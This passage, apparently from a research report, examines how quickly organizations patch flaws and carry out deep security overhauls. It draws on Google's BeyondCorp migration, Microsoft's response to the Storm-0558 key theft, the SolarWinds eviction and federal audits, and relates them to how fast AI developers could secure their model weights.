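Microsoft credits AI for the volume of fixes. The October release alone fixed more flaws than the company did in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one update, so customers do not have to install 1,400 fixes separately. But they often have to test updates before installing them widely. Many organizations were already struggling with that work, which takes more human effort than finding the flaws, according to *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (Krebs, 2026).

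Fixes for open-source software can be delayed at an earlier stage, because volunteers often have to write them. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations its Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and publishes a ledger of the flaws it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger's entries for early November showed 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. By those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

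The security firm VulnCheck made the criticism in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in all, and noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of them but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess.

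The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic also updates the ledger in occasional batches. Still, a count of 15 fixes against 12,000 findings would need a very large correction to show repair keeping up.

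AI can both find flaws and write patches, but in mid-2026 its patches were unreliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's normal behaviour. They often closed some routes to the flaw but missed others. The sample was small and difficult, and both developers have since released stronger models. Better models would reduce the time needed to write patches, but customers would still have to test and install them.

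### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers use very few published flaws. About 95,000 flaws were published in 2026 up to 10 November, while CISA's list of exploited flaws gained only 217 entries, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). Only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on the list by mid-October, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on just two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. The share was also small and fairly steady before the surge in published flaws. Qualys confirmed that attackers were using 357 remotely exploitable flaws out of the 48,172 published in 2025, or 0.74%. That share had stayed between 0.5% and 0.75% every year since 2022, while the number of flaws published each year nearly doubled.

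A security team that patches the exploited flaws first therefore has a far smaller job than the headline numbers suggest. But the total number of flaws about doubled, so if attackers used the same share in 2026 as in 2025, they used about twice as many. The team also has to find out which flaws attackers are using, and it often learns this only after the attacks have started.

Patching only the machines that are easy to patch would leave much of the danger. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, told Krebs that 44% of the year's exploited flaws were in edge devices or in tools that manage or remotely access other machines. Organizations patch edge devices slowly.

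### What patching speed implies for deeper upgrades

For a typical organization, patching times are a reasonable lower bound on how long a deeper upgrade takes. An organization that takes 43 days to install a ready-made fix on all its machines is unlikely to redesign its network in that time. Verizon has some direct evidence from the cloud accounts of companies that supply other companies. Half of the findings about missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication were resolved within a month. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, resolving half took almost eight months, even though the owners needed nothing from a software maker. They may have considered those problems less urgent, so the eight months may reflect priorities as well as difficulty.

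The lower bound is weaker for an AI developer that keeps its model weights on a few uniform machines. Such a developer could patch those machines in days, as Google did with most of its servers after Shellshock, even if the rest of the company took months. Its patching record would then be very weak evidence of how soon it could vet its staff or replace its hardware.

Fast patching does not show that a developer is close to the upper security levels. An SL5 attacker can use flaws that no software maker knows about, so a developer that installed every patch within an hour would still be vulnerable to them.

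## Google after 2009 and Microsoft after 2023

In late 2009, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Google, apparently through a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft did not yet know about. Patching could not have kept them out, and Google responded by redesigning its internal network. In 2023, hackers with ties to the same group used a stolen key to read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft began its own security overhaul. Both companies were rich and employed some of the best security engineers in the world, but Google was still working through the last difficult cases of its redesign in 2023. In July 2026, 32 months into its programme, Microsoft reported that it had met its targets for three of its objectives.

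### The attack on Google

The 2009 campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate major cyber incidents. At Google, the hackers stole intellectual property and got into some Gmail accounts. Google told the Board that the group also looked for the source code of companies' login systems and for the keys that sign login cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Anyone with such a key can make a valid cookie for another user without knowing that user's password.

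The first weeks of Google's response are hard to date. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that the company found other victims, shared the attackers' methods with the US government and made the attack public. He did not describe how Google removed the intruders. The podcaster Jack Rhysider, who was not involved, says that Google noticed the attack around Christmas, set up a huge war room and removed the hackers fairly quickly. Google announced the attack on 12 January 2010, so his account would put the removal within weeks, but he gives no date for it and doesn't explain how Google knew that the last foothold was gone.

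The longer response is much better documented. Walker described Google's old security as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". An attacker who got past the outer defenses had wide access, so Google set out to stop trusting anything just because it was inside the network.

It is unclear how much of this was due to Aurora. Walker presents the new design as a lesson of the attack. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) say in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that Google had recognized by 2011 that the old model was a problem, and the first reasons they list are about productivity. Employees were working from home, hotels and aeroplanes, and connecting to the office network from there was a nuisance. The time Google took could therefore be counted from either 2009 or 2011.

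### How Google moved to zero trust

Google called its zero-trust design BeyondCorp. Previously, a computer on the office network could connect directly to the company's servers. Under BeyondCorp it has to go through a gateway.

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google built a second network with the final rules already in force and moved computers onto it gradually. Google could instead have tightened the old network one server at a time, but each step might have broken something people needed. Any program that expected a direct connection to a server would fail on the new network, so most of the work was finding those programs and changing them before their users moved.

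The system first had to recognize Google's own computers, so each one needed a digital certificate, a file that proves the machine's identity. The security team built a service to issue the certificates. Separate teams wrote the software to install them on each operating system.

Google next introduced network admission control. Under a standard called 802.1X, the switch that connects a computer to the network requires it to identify itself before letting it on. A central policy server then determines which network the switch puts the computer on. Google had to reconfigure its switches across the company, and it used scripts to look for any it had missed. At first the policy server only made recommendations, using rules copied from the old system. Google gave it control once its recommendations rarely differed from the old system's results.

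According to Peck and colleagues, this layer "took years" to install fully. Google then needed several more years before the policy server could use the company's device inventory to decide how much access each device should have. The quality of the records was part of the difficulty. Tishbi and colleagues warn that wrong information about an employee or device leads to wrong access decisions, and they say Google worked hard to clean its data before making any major change.

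Before this was finished, other teams sampled the traffic passing through the company's routers to find programs that would break. Many employees kept files on shared servers that used an old protocol without adequate encryption or authentication. Google moved their home folders onto local disks with cloud backup, and replaced other uses of the servers with Google Drive or something similar. Some design software depended so heavily on the old file servers that it needed a special solution.

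For most programs the solution was the access proxy, a gateway that checks, encrypts and logs requests to web applications. Google had long preferred programs that run in a browser, so one gateway could handle most of its heavily used applications. The proxy also let employees reach those applications from anywhere without a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that places a remote computer on the office network. Google roughly estimated that the time this saved was worth more than the cost of the whole migration.

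Google still had to find out which employees were ready to move, so it installed a simulator of the new network's rules on their computers. While people kept working on the old network, the simulator recorded every connection the new rules would have blocked, along with the user affected and the service responsible. If a computer's traffic complied with the rules, an automatic process moved it to the new network. The simulator could also block the forbidden connections, which let people try the new rules and quickly go back if something failed.

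Once the web applications were behind the proxy, the automatic process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year. Google had already spent years on the certificates, the admission control, the gateway and a good record of its own traffic. An AI developer would need all of these in place before a trigger to move as quickly after it.

The method was flawed because any computer Google had not yet analysed stayed on the old network, and its user could keep building programs that depended on direct access. Google later reversed the rule, going from site to site and moving every computer unless its user's job required a program that still didn't work on the new network.

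Google was also very careful not to disrupt anyone. Employees with urgent work could postpone their own move on a web page, and the migration at first accounted for 0.8% of the issues that technical support handled, and later for 0.3%. A developer with a dangerous model to protect could accept far more disruption, and could probably move faster than Google did by letting some programs break for a while.

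### The last fifth of the migration

*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and Saltonstall, 2023) reports that the last 20% of the migration took a disproportionate share of the effort. Some programs could not present a certificate to the proxy. Others needed non-web connections or recognized users only by their network address. A few had worked only by accident, because the old network let almost anything through.

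Some of these programs supported the company's financial operations and physical security. Google gave the programs' users temporary exceptions to stay on the old network. Full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known problems, while contractors had to ask through a manager. Google also left a few openings in the new network for everyone, including direct connections to printers and to the chat servers that engineers use in emergencies.

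The exceptions lasted much longer than Google had planned. Gonçalves and colleagues report that management support faded after the main rollout succeeded, and that work on the remaining cases was underfunded. Google also switched off the data analysis that showed which programs people were using. The number of users with exceptions grew, in groups of dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less and less. An attacker who took over one of these users' computers would have had much the same wide access that Google had set out to remove.

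The pandemic helped shrink the old network, because it existed only in the offices and the offices had closed. During 2020 and 2021, many teams moved their awkward programs to the VPN as a stopgap. Google could then withdraw those teams' access to the old network, as long as they kept using the VPN after they returned to the office. The VPN still grants some trust based on network location, but it lets Google control which kinds of traffic are allowed and know who is responsible for each. In June 2023, about twelve years after Google decided the old model was a problem, it was still moving the remaining VPN users to something better.

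Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that waiting for teams to update their own systems does not work. Google made progress after it assembled a dedicated group of security engineers, support staff and project managers. This group found whoever was responsible for each set of users, tested a replacement with them and gave them a deadline months in advance. Teams could appeal to executives for more time. Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that other companies make every exception expire unless someone renews it. A developer that grants exceptions while hardening its systems in a hurry would need a similar rule, or the exceptions may still be in place years later.

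### Google's security keys

Google replaced its login method over the same period. Employees had been using one-time codes as a second proof of identity, which are not phishing-resistant. Kaczorowski and colleagues say Google began studying stronger methods in 2011, started giving out hardware security keys in 2013 and finished in 2015. They give phishing in general as the reason. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists hardware-backed login among the ways Google protected its identity systems after Aurora, so the attack was probably one motive among several.

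Google could not buy what it wanted in 2011, so it tested several methods and eventually helped design a new kind of security key. Employees could pick one up from an internal help desk at any office, though lawyers first had to deal with export and import rules. Many employees switched voluntarily because touching a key was easier than typing a code.

The applications were harder to change than the people. In 2013 many applications could not accept a security key. Google started with the tools its staff used every day, and asked outside suppliers to add key support to theirs. Because one central service generated all the one-time codes, engineers could see which applications still used them and work through the list. In 2015 Google began sending reminders to people who used a code, and it eventually blocked codes except in a few cases, such as setting up a new phone, when an employee could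 get one from a web page after signing in with a key.

Google seems to have spent most of its four years on work that later companies did not have to repeat. Twitter, for example, completed its rollout in three months. An AI developer that needed the special hardware for SL5 would be closer to Google's position in 2011, because it would have to help create the hardware before installing it.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

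A hacking group called Storm-0558 attacked Microsoft in 2023. Google's threat analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digitally signed pass that other programs accept in place of a password. With the key, the hackers could sign their own tokens.

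The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open work accounts too. In May and June 2023 the hackers read the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but ran into difficulties. Its login system for businesses already replaced keys automatically. The older consumer system was supposed to get the same technology, and in the meantime staff replaced its keys by hand. After one of these manual changes contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped making them, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active.

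The State Department noticed the theft and told Microsoft on 16 June 2023. It could see the intrusion because it paid for extra logs and had written its own alert to search them. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June. By 3 July, 17 days after the report, it had also replaced its other signing keys and fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open work accounts. The hackers went back to phishing almost at once, which is decent evidence that they had lost this way in. Before the report, Microsoft had not replaced its consumer keys for about two years. It already had most of what it needed to do so, but it had been unwilling to risk another outage.

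Microsoft never found out how the hackers got the key. Its investigators worked through 46 theories, including a malicious employee and a quantum computer. They found that the same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. The group had infected the machine of an engineer at another company, which Microsoft then bought, and Microsoft had connected that machine to its network. Microsoft had no logs of the key being taken, so it could only strengthen the places where it suspected the theft had happened.

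The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It was especially critical because other large cloud companies had redesigned their login systems after Aurora. Google, for example, now records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged one has no matching record. It also replaces keys automatically wherever it can. These companies compete with Microsoft and described their own systems to the Board, so their accounts may be flattering. But the criticism is hard to dismiss, because Microsoft already replaced keys automatically in one of its two login systems.

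### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it the following May. The company made security part of every employee's performance review and a factor in senior executives' pay. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) calls the programme the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history.

The table combines that update, from September 2024, with a second one from April 2025 and with Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) and *Securing our future* (2026). The later counts of objectives are from Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Some of the other November figures are from Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. A tenant is a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. A dash means these updates have no comparable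 figure.

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since launch | 10 | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Objectives complete or nearly so | – | 5 of 28 nearly complete | 5 of 28 nearly complete | 3 at target, 3 nearly complete |
| Objectives with significant progress | – | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Enforced in production systems | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user/device pairs |
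| Microsoft app tokens checked by standard software | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | 560,000 more | – |
| Credentials isolated between environments | – | about 94% | about 98% | 98.7% |
| Cloud flaws fixed within target time | – | 73% | 72% | – |

By April 2025, Microsoft said, it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work full time for 11 months. That comes to

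34,000 × 11 ÷ 12 ≈ 31,000 engineer-years.

The April figure may leave out later work, because Microsoft had already given the number of engineers as 34,000 in September 2024, about 11 months after the launch. If it covers all 17 months, an average of 22,000 engineers were working on the programme at any time. Microsoft also has a reason to count generously, and some of the engineers would probably have been doing security work anyway. Even half the stated effort would be far more than any AI developer could manage with its own staff.

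After this work, 5 of the 28 objectives were nearly complete, and the number was the same seven months later. That count understates progress, because the objectives are broad and many of the underlying measures kept improving. The share of tokens checked by standard software rose by 17 percentage points between September 2024 and April 2025, but by only about four in the next seven months. Microsoft had widened what it measured, which may explain part of the slowdown, but it looks like the pattern in which the last cases take the longest to fix.

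### Why 99.97% is hard to compare with 92%

The figures for phishing-resistant sign-in are the most impressive in the table, but they are not all measured the same way. The 92% for April 2025 is a share of employees' accounts, while the 99.97% for July 2026 is a share of user/device pairs, so a person with a laptop and a phone counts twice. Some of the increase may come from the change in what Microsoft counted.

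Suppose a company has 200,000 employees, each with one account and two devices. If 92% of accounts were protected, 16,000 accounts would not be. If 99.97% of account-device pairs were protected, 120 pairs would not be, and those could belong to between 60 and 120 people. That would be a large improvement, but Microsoft's figures don't show whether its own improvement was as large.

Both measures also leave out accounts that do not belong to a person. Practical 365's *Practical protection learning from Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* points out that the 92% excludes service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. An attacker can use a service account just as well as an employee's account, and a program cannot log in by touching a security key.

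### How long the signing system took

Microsoft's work on its signing keys is easier to time because its updates repeatedly cover the same system. The table shows months since the State Department's warning in June 2023.

| Step | Reported by | Months after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key cancelled | June 2023 | Less than 1 |
| Signing keys moved into tamper-resistant hardware and replaced automatically | September 2024 | 15 |
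| Consumer signing service moved to machines with encrypted memory | April 2025 | 22 |
| About 95% of the business system's signing machines moved to the same protection | November 2025 | 29 |

Microsoft's signing service was one of the most important systems in the company, it was fairly small, and everyone agreed that it came first. Microsoft still took well over a year to move the keys to better hardware and more than two years to protect nearly all the machines that use them. An AI developer's store of model weights is similar in some ways, since it is also small and valuable, and it sits behind software that many other systems depend on. Microsoft could not take its signing service offline for a month to rebuild it, because customers would have been unable to log in. A developer willing to stop using its most dangerous model would have more freedom.

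Microsoft's red team, engineers who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, also examined the signing system after the move to hardware, and Microsoft added protections in response. But Microsoft says the improvements address the routes it suspects the hackers used, so if it is wrong, the original route may still be open.

### The Russian intrusion of January 2024

On 12 January 2024, ten weeks after announcing the initiative, Microsoft detected another group of state hackers in its corporate systems. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) attributes the attack to a Russian group. The hackers got into an account in an old test tenant by password spraying, or trying common passwords on many accounts. The account had no multi-factor authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State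 Compromise* (2024), and its permissions let the hackers read the email of some senior leaders. Nearly two months later, Microsoft disclosed that they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

The Cyber Safety Review Board cited this intrusion as a further sign that Microsoft was not yet giving security enough priority. Ten weeks is too little time to judge an overhaul of this size, so the intrusion is better evidence of how secure Microsoft was at the start than of how well the programme worked. Microsoft had already announced its plans and begun to spend heavily on them, but state hackers could still get in through a forgotten test account with a guessable password.

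Microsoft then removed 5.75 million unused tenants by September 2024, and found and removed more than a million others in the following 14 months. The hackers had needed only one, and an organization that waits for a trigger before it starts to harden could likewise be breached through any weakness it has not yet fixed. An attacker who learns of its plans has a reason to act before the work is finished.

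An AI developer can probably find its old systems more easily, because it has had less time to accumulate them. But the intrusion also bears on what the developer should fix first. Microsoft had understandably started with the system that the Chinese group had exploited, but the Russian group came in another way. Multi-factor authentication on that one account, or fewer permissions, would have done more to stop the Russian group than months of work on signing keys.

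### Using AI to find and fix weaknesses

Microsoft has also begun to use AI in the overhaul. By November 2025, AI agents were repairing flaws in the open-source components of its software. About 72% of its services met the company's standard for security logs by then, and Microsoft was using AI to read the code of the rest, which engineers would otherwise have had to examine themselves.

Microsoft described a more ambitious system in July 2026. Several AI agents examine a cloud service's source code, network connections, access settings and behaviour while running. They look for weaknesses that become dangerous only in combination, such as a minor bug in a program that has more access than it needs. A reviewer who sees only the code would miss these. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings.

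That is a much better record than Anthropic's scanner had with curl's maintainers, who rejected more than half of its reports. Microsoft's agents have an advantage because they have access to each service's configuration. Microsoft's own staff also judged the results. In its update, the company didn't report the number of findings or how quickly engineers acted on them, so the 90% is evidence that the system is accurate but not that it has made the overhaul faster.

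Microsoft also reports many routine repairs. It had fixed more than 550,000 critical or high-risk flaws in open-source components, and automation was patching about 3 million flaws a month in its containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. In November 2025, Microsoft was fixing 72% of cloud flaws within its target time, almost the same share as in April, even though AI was helping to sort them. It had expanded the programme to cover more flaws in the meantime, so AI may have helped it keep up with a larger load without making repairs faster.

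### What could run in parallel and what had to wait

Both companies divided the work so that teams could proceed independently. Google's security team built its certificate service while network engineers reconfigured switches and other teams rewrote old programs. Microsoft pursued 28 objectives at once and appointed 14 deputy security chiefs to oversee risks in different parts of the business. Each overhaul would have taken much longer without this division of work.

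The work that a central team could do by itself went quickly. By September 2024, ten months after the launch, Microsoft had more than 99% of the physical machines on its production network in a central inventory. Work that required each product team to change its own software was slower. Two years in, Microsoft was 78% of the way through a plan to reduce the number of programs with very powerful access, and the figure for standard logs was 72%.

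Enforcement also had to wait until the companies knew what it would break. Google had its simulator, and Microsoft has a learning mode, in which a new network barrier observes traffic before blocking any. In November 2025, about 1.1 million of Microsoft's cloud resources were in learning mode and around 500,000 had full enforcement. This wait is hard to shorten with money. If the finance department runs a program once a year, it will appear in the traffic once a year, however many engineers are watching. AI that reads the program's code might find its network connections sooner. A company could also turn on enforcement and see who complains, which is faster but may stop something important.

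Outside suppliers also delayed Google in ways that money could not fix. Google had to ask them to support security keys, and it had to build special tunnels for commercial programs that it could not rewrite. More money would have helped with Google's long tail, which lasted as long as it did partly because management stopped funding the work. More money would probably also have helped Microsoft automate its consumer keys before 2023, when it had the technology but had not finished installing it.

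Microsoft's experience suggests that having to invent zero trust was not the only reason Google was slow. By 2023 zero trust was a familiar idea, and Microsoft sold products for it, yet most of the objectives in Microsoft's overhaul were unfinished after 32 months. A better reason to expect an AI developer to be faster is that it is much smaller. It has fewer old programs and employees to move, and it can concentrate on the systems that hold its weights. However, several leading developers rent computing power from Microsoft or Google, so part of their security depends on these two overhauls.

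Nearly everything known about the results comes from the companies themselves, and most of it measures how widely they applied their security measures. Google has published the share of computers it moved and the number of support requests this caused, while Microsoft has published counts of accounts, tenants and objectives. Neither has published an independent test of whether a state's hackers could still get in. The one thorough outside review, by the Cyber Safety Review Board, led Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the stolen key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program fails. It soon realized it had found no such file containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

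## Audits of US government upgrades after major breaches

Google and Microsoft mostly judged their own progress. US government agencies do the same, but auditors check some of their claims. Large agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who audits them and publishes the results, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for Congress. In December 2020, the government learned that Russian spies had been inside several of its networks for months. The White House responded with a series of orders and deadlines. Officials later reported that agencies had met most of them, but auditors found that agencies had been much slower to install the actual protections.

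### The SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. According to SolarWinds' chief executive, cited in GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019. In February 2020 the hackers began planting hidden code in a file that SolarWinds later sent to customers in routine updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, but the hackers went further in only a small number of networks, including those of nine federal agencies. Customers who updated Orion promptly were more exposed than those who put off updating.

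The hackers went unnoticed for more than a year, until a private security company found them and told CISA, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. On Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion at once and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. The order, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, explains that no patch was available and that disconnecting was the only known remedy. Agencies with the right skills first had to copy the memory of the infected machines, because switching a machine off destroys that evidence.

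An agency could disconnect Orion within a day because it had to find only one product and needed no new equipment. But disconnecting Orion did not remove hackers who had already moved to other machines, and CISA had evidence that the same group had also broken in by routes unrelated to Orion. In January 2021, CISA sorted federal networks into three categories. The first had never run the affected versions. The second had run them, but investigators could show that the hidden code had done no more than signal to the hackers. In the third, the hackers had done more than receive that signal, and the agency had to keep the infected machines disconnected until it had consulted CISA about rebuilding them.

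### Removing the intruders

In May 2021, five months after the order to disconnect, CISA published its instructions for removing the hackers. The instructions applied to the third category and divided the removal into three phases.

In the pre-eviction phase, an agency works out how far the hackers could have got. It maps which machines trust each other, traces every account that Orion used and searches for known signs of the group. It also reduces the number of machines that can reach the internet. If the agency cannot show that all activity on those accounts was innocent, it must assume that the hackers hold the most powerful credentials on the Orion server. Staff must use phones or systems outside the compromised network to plan the eviction, in case the hackers are reading their email.

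In the eviction phase, the agency cuts its whole network off from the internet for three to five days and follows a fixed sequence of steps. Early on, it resets the master key that a Windows network uses to sign its login passes. It has to do this twice because the network still accepts passes signed with the previous key. Staff then remove the malicious software they have found, rebuild infected machines, replace passwords and other secrets across the network, and repair the links to Microsoft's cloud. The order matters because an intruder who still has a way in can steal the new passwords.

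In the post-eviction phase, the agency tells its leaders what risk remains, and they decide whether to reconnect. The agency then has to check that the eviction worked. CISA warned that if an agency did only part of the work, there would be a substantial risk that the hackers would remain undetected in its systems.

An eviction therefore takes much longer than the three to five days offline. In June 2021, six months after the order to disconnect, CISA was still helping agencies in the third category remove the hackers, according to passages from GAO's full report quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). GAO reported in January 2022 that the response to SolarWinds was continuing, although agencies had completed the steps required after a separate Chinese attack on Microsoft's email servers.

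GAO thought CISA's work with the agencies gave some confidence that the hackers had gone, but said they might still have undiscovered access. According to SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*, only nine agencies could say confidently whether the hackers had been active on their networks. Eleven said they had networks where the hackers could have been active, and at least six could not produce enough data to tell.

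The main problem was missing logs, the records computers keep of who did what. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. On the day of the order, an agency with 180 days of logs could look back only to mid-June 2020, four months after the hackers began tampering with SolarWinds' code.

Under harden on trigger, an AI developer that reaches its trigger has to know whether someone is already in its network. It can add better protections at that point, but checking for earlier intrusions requires logs that it was already keeping.

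### The executive order of May 2021

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, partly in response to SolarWinds. The order gave agencies 60 days to write a plan for adopting zero trust, and 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption. Every action with a deadline was due by May 2022. The order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which later investigated Microsoft.

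GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024) checked the results nearly two years after that. It identified 55 requirements for the agencies that lead and oversee the rest, mainly CISA, OMB and NIST. Those agencies had fully completed 49 and partly completed five, and one no longer applied.

This is a good record, but most of the 55 requirements were to write or receive documents. On zero trust, OMB had to receive the agencies' plans and issue guidance, and it did both. On multi-factor authentication and encryption, CISA had to receive progress reports, along with a written explanation from any agency that failed to adopt the measures on time. CISA could therefore complete its requirement even if agencies missed their deadlines.

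GAO acknowledged this limit and chose the 55 to examine leadership. Central guidance is also useful, since agencies that each write their own plan will probably repeat one another's mistakes. But the count of 49 does not measure how many government computers became safer.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, says it finished the required encryption of stored data on its 149 critical systems in December 2023, 31 months after the order. *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports no problems in a random sample of 50 of these systems, so the agency's claim seems to have been true.

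The IRS then moved on to less critical systems, and by April 2025 it had encrypted 254 of the 291 (87%) in the next group. It cancelled all further work after June because of "changing priorities" at the Treasury Department. This left 37 systems in that group and 89 in a later one unencrypted. In November 2025 officials told the auditors they planned to restart the work.

TIGTA also checked how the IRS protected its encryption keys, which a count of encrypted systems would not show. Staff needed access cards to log on to the servers that held the keys, and they stored the cards in locked cabinets. Nobody had changed the cabinet combinations as required, because the people responsible did not know they had to. At two sites, the auditors entered restricted areas without signing the log.

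### Event logging

The SolarWinds breach had shown how badly agencies needed logs, so the executive order required OMB to set a logging standard. OMB issued it on 27 August 2021 and gave agencies two years to reach the top tier. The table shows how far 23 large civilian agencies had got by the final deadline, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023).

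| Tier | What the agency logs | Deadline | Agencies at this tier, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not everything in the most critical class | – | 17 |
| 1 | Everything in the most critical class | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2 | The intermediate class as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3 | Every required class | August 2023 | 3 |

OMB's task was to write the policy, which took three and a half months. Twenty agencies missed the final deadline, and 17 of them had also missed the first one a year earlier.

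The scoring makes the agencies look worse than they were. An agency stays at tier 0 until all its systems meet the tier 1 standard, and one agency was at tier 0 with 98% of the work done. The tiers also hide large differences between agencies. Another agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to finish unless it got enough money to hire contractors. The strict rule is still defensible, because an attacker benefits from any system without logs.

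Storage was one of the main obstacles, and 17 agencies said they needed more. One was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. It expected to need 70 terabytes a day to comply. Over a year that comes to

70 × 365 = 25,550 terabytes,

compared with about 2,600 before. Somebody also has to read the logs, and an official at one agency thought that the team responsible would have to triple in size. Seventeen agencies mentioned a shortage of money or other resources. Officials said that two years was too short to obtain funding for the staff and software and then put them to use.

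An AI company could approve such a purchase in a week, so it should be able to move faster than the agencies, but it would still have to connect each of its systems to the new storage. Twelve agencies said that gaps in their technology or the complexity of their existing systems made the logging difficult.

The three agencies that reached the top tier within two years were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration said they had succeeded because of work that began before OMB issued the standard. Agriculture, for example, had been merging its security monitoring centres under a 2018 order.

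The same agencies did better on another part of the executive order, which required them to install endpoint detection software. The software runs on laptops and servers, looks for signs of an attack and can respond automatically. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies reported that it covered at least 80% of their machines. An agency can install it on thousands of machines at once, and CISA had set aside $257 million to help pay for the software and for network monitoring. However, the target was only 80% of machines, while an agency that had completed 98% of its logging still fell short of the logging requirement.

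Other official scores were also a poor guide to agencies' logging. Inspectors general gave the Justice Department 5 out of 5 for its incident response procedures in fiscal year 2022, but a year later the department was at tier 0 for logging. The Small Business Administration met the logging standard in 2023, but an audit of fiscal year 2025 found it below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas of security, according to FedScoop. The agency may have got worse in the meantime, or it may have been good at logging and poor at most other things.

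### Zero trust in civilian agencies

In January 2022 OMB gave agencies a more ambitious goal. They had until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to complete a list of steps towards zero trust. They had to use phishing-resistant authentication for their staff, keep a complete inventory of their devices, encrypt internal traffic, and start labelling sensitive documents automatically. They also had to submit a plan and appoint someone to lead the work.

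A few weeks before the deadline, Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, said that the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range" and that completion across the government had risen from 81% to 87%. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that she did not say precisely which goals these percentages measured.

NASA is one of the 24. It divides its computers into three groups: corporate systems such as email and payroll, systems for its space missions and research centres, and the systems of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) found that, six months after the deadline, the agency had made progress on the corporate systems but had not started on the other two groups. The office in charge of the effort managed only 51.3% of NASA's computers. It had budgeted $211 million for its own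 share up to 2029, and nobody had worked out what the rest would cost.

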